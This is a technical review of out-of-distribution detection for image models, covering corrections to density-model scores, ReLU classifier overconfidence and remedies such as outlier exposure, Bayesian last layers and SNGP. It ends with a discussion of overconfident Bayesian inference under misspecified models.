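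Explanations based on how SVHN relates to CIFAR-10 as a whole do not easily account for these results. Two of the three models reproduced nearly the full ranking after training on a single image, from which they could not have learned CIFAR-10's variance or typical set. The inductive bias that Kirichenko and colleagues described for flows fits the results better, although it cannot come from architecture alone. Glow produces part of the ranking before any training, with a correlation of 0.48, but iGPT and PixelCNN++ produce almost none of it until they are trained to predict pixels. Lu and colleagues consider it an open problem why such different networks produce the same ranking.

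## Corrections tried on image density models

If we knew the density of the foreign images, we could write down the best possible detector. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, no score catches more foreign images at a given rate of false alarms than the ratio

p_foreign(x) / p(x),

where p is the density of the training distribution. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Järve, Haavel and Kull point out that ranking images by low density alone is therefore optimal if the foreign density is the same everywhere. In pixel space, that describes random noise, which Glow already rates correctly. House numbers look nothing like noise, so detecting them takes either a better guess at p_foreign or a signal other than the density. Researchers have tried both since 2018.

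### Dividing by a second density

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained PixelCNN++ on clothing and found that an image's density had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. An MNIST digit is mostly black, so it gets a high density whatever the digit looks like. They treated each image as a background part and an independent semantic part, and cancelled the background with a second model:

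LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x).

The background model p₀ has the same architecture as the main model but trains on corrupted copies of the images, in which typically 10% to 20% of the pixels have random values. An image is classed as out-of-distribution if the ratio of its likelihood under the main model to its likelihood under p₀ is low. The method assumes that both models capture backgrounds equally well and that the corruption has kept p₀ from learning the shapes in the images.

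The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.93 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The method was less effective on the problem that motivated it, recognising DNA fragments from bacteria discovered after the training data's cutoff date, where the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues also needed foreign data to choose the corruption rate. They used pictures of letters for the FashionMNIST model and greyscale photographs for the CIFAR-10 model, though they note that simulated foreign data can serve instead.

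Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, replaced the background model with an ordinary lossless image compressor. A compressor that stores an image in L bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^−L, so its file sizes can stand in for the second density. With L(x) as the compressed size in bits per dimension and d as the number of dimensions, the score is

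S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x),

and a high S marks an image as foreign. The assumption is that the model beats the compressor by a wide margin only on the kind of image it trained on.

Glow's scores average 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for images of house numbers. Suppose one image of each kind has its average score, and the compressor needs 4.5 bits per dimension for the photograph and 2.6 for the house number (the compressor figures are invented).

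| | CIFAR-10 photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Model's code length, −log₂ p | 10,629 bits | 7,342 bits |
| Compressor's code length | 13,824 bits | 7,987 bits |
| Model's length minus compressor's | −3,195 bits | −645 bits |
| S, in bits per dimension | −1.04 | −0.21 |

The photograph looks further out of distribution than the house number if judged by the model's code length alone. Subtracting the compressor's code length reverses the order, because the model saves far fewer bits relative to the compressor on the house number. This happens whenever the compressor needs over 1.07 bits per dimension more for the photograph than for the house number. S is negative for both images, so a threshold of zero, which Serrà and colleagues suggest as one option, would classify both as in-distribution.

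The results depend heavily on the compressor. With Glow and FLIF, a modern image format, the AUROC was 0.950 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.997 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. JPEG2000 gave 0.974 on the first pair but 0.493, about chance, on the second. PNG gave 0.787 and 0.841. One can choose a compressor without seeing out-of-distribution data by taking whichever makes the smallest files, which was nearly always FLIF. This rule is sensible, although it would have missed the best result on SVHN, which came from JPEG2000.

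### Flagging unusual densities

A different approach is to reject densities that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built such a test for batches of M images. It flags a batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. To set ε, they drew 50 batches from held-out images of the training kind, computed the same gap for each, and took the 99th percentile. The test assumes that all the images in a batch come from one source, and that foreign images differ from the training images in average density.

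Averaging over a batch narrows the random spread by a factor of √M but leaves the gap between datasets as it was, so larger batches are easier to classify. With two images per batch, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and 14% of MNIST batches under one trained on FashionMNIST. With ten, it flagged all of them, with false alarms at 1% to 2%. (Serrà and colleagues list 0.420 and 0.140 in a table of AUROCs. These appear to be the shares of two-image batches flagged, and as AUROCs they would make the test look worse than guessing.)

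The test fails when average densities coincide. Under a Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution of densities as the faces, and no batch size could separate them reliably. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that two images can have the same log density under a flow even though their Gaussian and volume terms are very different. Their method computes several statistics T₁, T₂, … of each image, estimates how often each value occurs among the training images, and adds up the logarithms:

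score(x) = Σ log q_j(T_j(x)).

Each q_j is a smoothed histogram of one statistic over the training set, and a low score marks an image as out of distribution. For Glow, the statistics are the log density and its two terms. The sum treats them as independent, which is false because the log density is the sum of the other two, but the method still works well. The AUROC was 0.973 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and for faces against CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.404 with the raw density to 0.861. A version that drops the independence assumption scored 0.955 and 0.949 on the same two pairs. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, with a variational autoencoder and a different set of statistics, the version that assumes independence scored 0.998 and the other scored 0.997.

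### Penalising disagreement within an ensemble

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five density models from different starting points and scored each image by

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

with both taken over the five models. WAIC stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, and low values mark foreign images. The assumption is that the models disagree more about images unlike their training data. The AUROC rose from 0.075 to 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.423 to 0.766 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

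"WAIC, but Why?" shows that for a simple Gaussian the WAIC score is highest at the centre, as the density is, so in theory it should not have been able to reject house numbers. Other groups found that it couldn't. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models, and SVHN images scored as high as CIFAR-10 images or higher, even when they used the original optimiser or early stopping. With five PixelCNN++ models, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.221 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

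The formula subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so the ranking depends on the units. For example, dividing every log density by 3,072 to get a score per dimension makes the penalty 3,072 times weaker relative to the mean. A difference in units could explain part of the conflict, but this is a guess.

### The same scores on other models

The researchers who proposed these corrections tested them on different models, so their results are hard to compare. Two groups have each compared several methods on the same models. Morningstar and colleagues used Glow for colour images and a variational autoencoder for greyscale ones. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, used ResFlow, a flow without coupling layers, for both types of image.

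| Score | SVHN, Glow | SVHN, ResFlow | MNIST, autoencoder | MNIST, ResFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw density | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.931 | 0.880 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.851 | 0.503 | 0.972 |
| Complexity correction | – | 0.794 | – | 0.881 |
| Typicality of a single image | 0.870 | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.770 |
| Density of states | 0.973 | – | 0.998 | – |
| WAIC | 0.143 | – | 0.950 | – |

(The SVHN columns use models trained on CIFAR-10, and the MNIST columns use models trained on FashionMNIST.)

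The raw density already separates clothing from digits fairly well on both of these models, so a high score on that pair is weak evidence for a correction. CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the better test, and only density of states stays close to a perfect score on it, in an experiment run by the method's inventors. The likelihood ratio fails on Glow, but this may be due to the background model used rather than the method. On all eight out-of-distribution datasets that Morningstar and colleagues tried with the CIFAR-10 model, the ratio's AUROC was within 0.001 of the raw density's, so their background model evidently had almost no effect on the ranking.

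Corrections can also make a working detector fail. With ResFlow trained on MNIST and tested on images of clothing, the raw density has an AUROC of 0.979. The complexity correction lowers this to 0.341, and the likelihood ratio lowers it to 0.087. When choosing between a raw and a corrected score, it would help to know whether the foreign images will be simpler or more complex than the training images.

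House numbers are also an easy test, because they are easy to tell from photographs of animals. CIFAR-100 is harder, because it contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but of 100 mostly different kinds of thing. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, density of states reaches an AUROC of only 0.57 and WAIC 0.53, and the typicality test flags only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. The complexity correction seems to do better, at 0.736. But Serrà and colleagues compared foreign images with the training images themselves, and CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.618 against the same training images, when they should have scored 0.5. Much of the apparent success therefore comes from the difference between images the model has trained on and images it has not. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 scored 0.535 and CIFAR-10's test images 0.514. Upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs are harder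 still, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53 for every score that Morningstar and colleagues tried. In both of these harder tests, the foreign images resemble the training images in colour, texture and complexity, but differ in what they show.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

One response is to model a classifier's features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features from the last hidden layer of a trained classifier and scored each image by the density of its feature vector. The AUROC was 0.933 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.865 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where it was much better than any of the pixel scores. They did not test FashionMNIST against MNIST.

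Much of this result clearly comes from the features, since the distance to the nearest training images in the same feature space, which involves no density model, scored 0.927 and 0.897. The classifier learned those features from labels, which the pixel models never had. The quality of the density estimate still made a difference on CIFAR-10, where a single Gaussian fitted to the same features averaged only 0.692 on CIFAR-100 and a similar dataset, compared with 0.873 for the diffusion model. On ImageNet-200, a harder dataset, the diffusion density fell to 0.522 against similar images, while the Gaussian scored 0.709. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

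Kim and Yoon kept the pixel density but changed its input. As noise raises the entropy of an image and lowers its density, they add more noise to images that look foreign:

x′ = x + noise, with standard deviation α(1 − λ).

Here λ is the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any training image, with features taken from a network trained on ImageNet, and α is a constant. The flow then scores x′. With ResFlow, the AUROC was 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.921 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

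The flow contributes little to these excellent scores, since using λ alone as the detector gives 0.995 and 0.945. Kim and Yoon also gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and it scored 0.994 and 0.944. In that version the flow can only measure the amount of noise, which λ already sets.

One experiment, meant to show that the flow can contribute something, replaced λ with random numbers that separate the two datasets only moderately well. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, these numbers had an AUROC of 0.759 alone and 0.816 when combined with the flow. But the flow's raw density has an AUROC of 0.997 on that pair, so the procedure lost most of the flow's ability to separate the datasets.

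Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, look instead at z, the list of numbers that a flow produces from an image. The Gaussian term of the density depends only on the length of z, so it misses any structure in z that leaves the length unchanged. If the image is of the training kind and the flow is accurate, the thousands of numbers in z should look like independent draws from one standard normal distribution, and a single image is enough to test this. Their score combines two statistics:

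score(x) = max(F_A(A), F_C(C)).

A is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures how far the numbers in z depart from a normal distribution. C is the standard deviation of z's power spectrum divided by its mean. C is close to 1 when the numbers in z are independent and normal, and higher when z retains traces of the image. F_A and F_C convert each statistic to its percentile among held-out images from the training distribution. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, this score consistently outperformed the raw density, single-image typicality and density of states.

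They also shrink the larger images rather than enlarge the smaller ones when two datasets differ in resolution, because enlarged images are blurry and a detector can tell the datasets apart by the blur alone. They cite DiffPath, a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its inventors switched from enlarging to shrinking.

### A better detector with the same density

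None of the corrections to pixel models changes the density p that the model assigns to an image. Glow still gives house numbers a far higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, even when the complexity score S separates the two almost perfectly. S is useful for deciding which images to reject, but it is not the probability of an image, since the probabilities it implies need not sum to one.

Better density models sometimes make better detectors. When Serrà and colleagues enlarged their Glow model in two steps, the complexity-corrected AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.765 to 0.783 and then to 0.950. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the flow that fitted its data worse was the better detector.

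A flow's density can also be badly calibrated on the images it was trained on. An accurate Glow would map CIFAR-10 images to a thin shell about 55.4 from the centre of the Gaussian, but Choi and colleagues found average distances of between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. They reported perfect detection of house numbers with these same models. Nalisnick and colleagues had a related problem when they estimated H from the model's own samples, as the theory of typical sets prescribes. The samples' densities were so spread out that, with a model trained on pictures of clothing, the test missed every batch of 25 pictures of letters. When they computed H from real training images instead, the test detected every batch.

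Bomatter and colleagues prove that held-out images from the training distribution are enough to set a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate, even if the flow is inaccurate. There is no such guarantee for the share of out-of-distribution images that go undetected, because it depends on what those images are.

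## A ReLU classifier far from its training data

A density model protects a classifier only indirectly. A simpler safeguard is to reject the classifier's answer when its own confidence is low. This works only if confidence falls as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks, one of the most common kinds, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves ever farther from the training data in almost any direction.

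### Why the scores are piecewise linear

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, t), so it passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates layers of these units with layers that take weighted sums and add constants. For a given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, which is itself just a weighted sum. Around any input x, the class scores are therefore

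f(x) = Vx + a,

where the matrix V and the vector a depend only on which units are on. The switching points divide the input space into flat-sided regions. There are finitely many of them, because N units have at most 2^N on-off patterns, and each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. Convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling do not change this picture.

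### The theorem

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a convex region and later return to it, and there are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

In that last region the score of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. The gap between classes k and l is

α⟨vₖ − vₗ, x⟩ + (aₖ − aₗ).

This gap goes to +∞ or −∞ unless ⟨vₖ − vₗ, x⟩ is exactly zero. If no two rows of V are identical, that happens only for exceptional directions of x, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" x.

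The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and it gives the top class a confidence of

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every gap grows, so every exponential shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

For a small example, let a network have one input and two classes, with A correct above 1 and B correct below it. All the training inputs lie between 0 and 2. After training, the score of A minus the score of B is

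g(x) = 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 2) − 3.

Between 0 and 2 only the first unit is on, and the gap is 3x − 3, which correctly changes sign at 1. Beyond 2 both units are on, and the gap is x + 1. The table shows the confidence in A before and after temperature scaling, which divides the gap by T.

| Input x | Gap | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (edge of the data) | 3 | 95.3% | 81.8% | 57.4% |
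| 4 | 5 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 11 | 99.998% | 99.6% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 101 | ~100% | ~100% | 99.996% |

A confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of 6.9T, which the network reaches at x = 5.9 for T = 1, at 12.8 for T = 2 and at 68 for T = 10. A higher temperature only moves the point where confidence becomes extreme, and it also lowers confidence on the training data. It does not help a detector either, because with two classes, dividing the gap by T leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so x = 100 still ranks as more familiar than any training input.

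The theorem does not cover inputs below zero in this network. Both units are off there, so the gap stays at −3 and the confidence in B stays at 95.3% however far the input moves. The theorem assumes that the two rows of V differ, but in this region they are identical. Hein and colleagues think normal training would hardly ever produce identical rows.

### Radial basis functions and bounded images

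The problem does not affect every classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores class k by

fₖ(x) = Σ cₖₗ exp(−γ|x − xₗ|²),

where the sum runs over the training inputs xₗ. Far from all of them, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. All the probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

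r² ≥ (1/γ) log(C / log(1 + Kε)),

where C is the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients. With two classes, γ = 1 and C = 10, a distance of 2.5 brings both probabilities to between 49% and 51%.

The ReLU theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To see how much of the effect remains within that range, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs fell outside the pixel range, so the team projected them back into it. On each of four datasets, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the projected inputs.

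A CIFAR-10 classifier gave images of house numbers a mean confidence of 80%. The theorem does not explain this figure, because these images have pixel values in the same range as the CIFAR-10 photographs and so do not lie far out on a ray. The more general reason for the high confidence is that the training loss puts no weight on such images.

### Training on noise

One remedy is to give them some weight. Hein and colleagues added a penalty on noise images z to the usual loss:

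average cross-entropy on training images + λ E[maxₖ log p(k | z)].

The penalty is smallest when all classes are equally probable. Half of the noise images are training images with shuffled pixels, half are random pixels, and all are blurred. This method is called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to search for the input with the highest confidence, and applies the penalty there. The table shows mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10% is the minimum.

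| Images scored | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

CEDA lowers confidence on noise but not on slightly altered noise, while ACET lowers it on both. Both methods also greatly reduce overconfidence on house numbers without raising test error. Neither makes a difference on CIFAR-100, whose images look like the training data. An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. On CIFAR-10, confidence on scaled noise still reached 99.9%, at a median scaling factor of 45.3, which is larger than before.

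### Real and generated outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real photographs instead of noise. They fine-tuned classifiers to give equal probabilities to all classes on a large, varied set of web images, after removing any that appear in the CIFAR datasets. They used low confidence to detect images from other sources. Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10, from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100, and from 0.649 to 0.922 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. A similar penalty raised the AUROC of the density model PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.158 to 0.758.

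The outliers used in training need not resemble the unfamiliar images that the classifier will later receive. For example, training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. The outliers must be varied, however. When Hendrycks and colleagues made them by adding noise to the training images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and failed to detect new kinds of outlier. With ten classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR, a detection score for which higher is better) of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random photographs are not very informative outliers for finding defects in manufactured goods, where the anomalies are subtle.

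In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (January 2026), Tang, Du and colleagues proposed generating the outliers. An autoencoder first compresses each training image into a short code. They then compute an optimal transport map, which moves a uniform distribution onto these codes with the smallest total squared distance. The map divides the space into cells, one for each training image, and jumps at the boundaries between them. At the 10% of boundaries where the direction changes most, they blend the two neighbouring codes and decode the result into an image with features of both. These images make up half of each training batch, and their target is equal probability for every class.

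The new method lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on house numbers from 84.2% to 13.2%, compared with 55.8% for outlier exposure and 82.2% for ACET. Hein and colleagues had measured a much lower 26.3% for ACET, so the ranking of the methods may depend on how each group trained its networks. On CIFAR-100, the new method lowered confidence only from 86.0% to 64.8%.

Tang and colleagues' method raised test error on CIFAR-10 from 5.79% to 7.52%, or 30% more mistakes, although they describe it as not sacrificing accuracy. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Confidence on photographs of plants and animals from another collection fell from 35.8% to 31.0%, while test error on ImageNet rose from 23.9% to 26.4%. Mean confidence on ImageNet's own test images rose to 88.9%, although accuracy was 73.6%. This gap implies an ECE of at least 0.15, but the paper reports 0.027, so the figures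 cannot all describe the same model on the same images.

### A Bayesian last layer

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) left the trained network as it was and changed only how it turns scores into probabilities. They kept every layer but the last fixed, and these layers supply the features φ(x). With two classes, the last layer computes the difference between the two class scores, wᵀφ(x). A Laplace approximation replaces the trained weights w with a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ equals those weights and whose covariance Σ comes from the curvature of the loss, so that sharper curvature means less uncertainty.

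The gap is then Gaussian too, with mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging the class probability over this distribution gives approximately 1/(1 + e^−z), where

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far out along a ray, the features grow in proportion to α, so φ ≈ αu for some fixed vector u. The numerator grows like α. The variance grows like α², so its square root also grows like α. The two cancel, and z settles at

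μᵀu / √((π/8) uᵀΣu).

Confidence therefore levels off below 1. Suppose that in the small example the weights 3 and −2 are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the constant is known. Confidence is then 86.7% at x = 2, falls to 79.6% at x = 10 and levels off at 75.6%. None of the network's predictions change, because z always has the same sign as μᵀφ.

This plateau need not be near 50%. Its height depends on Σ, which shrinks as data accumulate. If the two standard deviations were 0.1, which would take roughly a hundred times as much data, confidence would level off at 99.999%. A wider prior lowers the plateau but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior's width by balancing performance on validation images against low confidence on random noise, so their method also relies on artificial inputs far from the training data.

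On noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, the last-layer method lowered the mean confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST, however, confidence stayed at 99.9%, and fell to 55.6% only with a more elaborate method that makes every layer approximately Bayesian. The benefit was slight for real images from another dataset, with the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rising from 0.958 to 0.964. The last-layer method does add little computing time. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2, compared with 151 seconds for the more elaborate method.

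### Networks that track distance

RBF classifiers become uncertain far from their training data, but distances between raw pixels poorly reflect differences in what images show. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines the two kinds of model. Its spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with the distance between an input's features and those of the training data. The approximation uses 1,024 cosine features, which are bounded, so the scores cannot grow without limit as they do in the theorem.

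This only helps if inputs that differ also have different features. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g never changes by more than a fraction c of the change in its input, a stack of L blocks keeps distances between

(1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L

times their original size. Spectral normalization aims to enforce the limit on g by shrinking any weight matrix that stretches its input too much. The guarantee is loose for deep networks. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, distances could still shrink a thousandfold.

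In the original tests, SNGP performed about as well as an ensemble of ten networks at a sixth of the running time. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN its AUPR was 0.990, compared with 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.781 for an ordinary network. A survey from July 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still lists it among the strongest methods that use a single network. A benchmark published in November 2026 gives a less favourable picture. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, implemented 23 methods in one software package and measured these AUROCs:

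| Method | ImageNet, similar foreign images | ImageNet, dissimilar foreign images | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 |

SNGP was worse than the ordinary network in all three columns. The ensemble was better in all three and the Laplace approximation only in the two ImageNet columns, and none of the gains were large. (Temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs when there are more than two classes, which may be why it helps here.)

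### Uncertain labels and foreign inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using a classifier's confidence to detect out-of-distribution inputs is fundamentally mistaken. Confidence measures how clearly one known label beats the others, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a network only to tell the known classes apart does not require it to learn anything about the latter.

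To demonstrate this, they trained a network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then used dogs as the foreign class. The features that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck do not distinguish it from a dog, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A detector based on the distance from an input's features to the nearest class had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence is computed from the same features, so it cannot separate cats from dogs where their features coincide.

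Conversely, a classifier can have low confidence on familiar photographs, as it does on many ImageNet images that show several objects and so fit more than one label. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based detectors distinguished such images from ones outside the training distribution, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

They then examined the usual remedies:

- **Scale.** They trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and foreign features, as a stand-in for the best possible detector. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a hard set of foreign images, and the practical detectors did worse.
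- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These capture uncertainty about the parameters, which disappears with enough data, whereas foreign inputs do not. In a test with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew. The rising plateau in the small example has the same cause.
- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the familiar classes, which the network should have recognised.
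- **An extra class for foreign images.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.

Defenders of these detectors have several replies. The dog experiment shows a detector can fail, but Zhang and colleagues had already proved that every detector fails on something. A three-class network is also an extreme case. An ordinary network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes achieves 0.872 against CIFAR-100, and Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps. Their argument about ensembles is strongest in the limit of infinite data, and an ensemble still improved detection at ImageNet scale in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark. The stand-in for the best detector was linear, so a nonlinear detector might do better with the same features.

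Another reply is that users often care less about where an input came from than about whether the answer is right. If a detector of foreign images flags a photograph because it contains several objects, that is a false alarm, but it may still be sensible to pass the photograph to a person. Confidence is useful for choosing which answers to reject, even if it is a poor test of whether an image is foreign. Hofman and colleagues tested this use by rejecting networks' least certain ImageNet answers first. Averaged over all rejection rates, the accuracy of the remaining answers was 92.7% for an ordinary network and 93.5% for an ensemble.

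Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical defence of low confidence on inputs outside the training domain. If the labels there could follow any rule, equal probabilities give the best worst-case score under both the Brier score and the log-likelihood. But a network can do this only if it can detect which inputs lie outside the domain, and Li and colleagues say a classifier cannot be expected to detect them. Spectral normalization is meant to help by keeping different inputs apart in feature space. SNGP, which uses it, scored below an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, which gives little reason to think the normalization succeeds.

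Outlier exposure is easier to defend because it does train the network on foreign inputs. How much accuracy it loses also depends on the strength of the penalty, which Hendrycks and colleagues set low enough to have a negligible effect on the original task. A low penalty does not guarantee accuracy on shifted images, so anyone using the method should measure accuracy on those too. Some loss may be acceptable in a system that can hand difficult cases to a person, but it is harder to justify in one that must keep working in fog or with a new camera.

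## Bayesian inference with a wrong model: a regression and a coin

A Bayesian last layer becomes more confident far from its training data as the dataset grows, because its uncertainty about the parameters shrinks. If the model is misspecified, this uncertainty can shrink around an answer that the data do not support, even without distribution shift. The simplest example uses a coin.

### Two wrong models of a fair coin

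Suppose a coin is fair, but a statistician considers only two models of it. Under model A the probability of heads is 0.4, and under model B it is 0.6. The models are equally wrong, and each has a prior probability of one half. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) works out how Bayes' rule updates these prior probabilities.

Each head multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by 0.405 with every toss:

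log (P(B) / P(A)) = 0.405 × (heads − tails).

After n tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √n. Odds of more than 99 to 1 require a difference of at least 12 in either direction. After 10,000 tosses the standard deviation is 100, so a difference smaller than 12 is rare.

| Tosses | Datasets in which one model's probability exceeds 99% |
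|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.1% |

For example, 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses is an ordinary result for a fair coin, but it gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 in favour of B. These odds only compare B with A. B predicts 6,000 heads with a standard deviation of 49, so the result is 19 standard deviations from its prediction, and anyone who compared B with the data directly would reject it.

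This can also happen when the two models are not exactly tied. If A gives heads a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is slightly less wrong than B, and its posterior probability eventually approaches 1. After n tosses, the log odds have shifted towards A by about 0.0074n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.364√n, so the average shift exceeds the standard deviation only after some 2,400 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, B still has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. Yang and Zhu found that such errors occur in more than 1% of datasets throughout the range from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The problem does not arise when both models are wrong in the same direction, as with heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.42.

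In large samples, if the two models are equally wrong and make different predictions at their best-fitting parameters, the posterior probability of each goes to 0 or 1. If their best-fitting versions coincide, the probability keeps varying from one dataset to the next without being forced to the extremes. Yang and Zhu give the example of an accurate balance, where in one model its bias is negative and in the other it is positive. Across datasets, the posterior probability of a negative bias is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the assumed measurement noise is correct, but is concentrated near 0 and 1 if the assumed noise is too small.

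### Evolutionary trees

The coin is a simplified version of a problem in biology. An evolutionary tree shows the order in which species split from their common ancestors, and biologists often compare possible trees by Bayesian inference, using a model of how DNA changes along the branches. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. Probabilities of 100% later became so common that researchers usually print only the lower ones. Some of these 100% values must be spurious, because different models of DNA change can give near certainty to conflicting trees from the same data.

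Yang and Zhu suggest that the coin's mechanism is a major cause. All the trees share the same flawed model of DNA change, so even the true tree is part of a wrong model, and the others may be only slightly worse. To test this, they simulated DNA for four species from a tree with one very short internal branch, letting mutation rates differ between sites, then analysed it with a model that assumes equal rates. With 1,000 sites, a wrong tree had a probability above 99% in 3.8% of datasets. With 10,000 sites, this rose to 16.6%, and the true tree had a probability below 1% in a quarter of the datasets. With enough data, the analysis does eventually favour the true tree.

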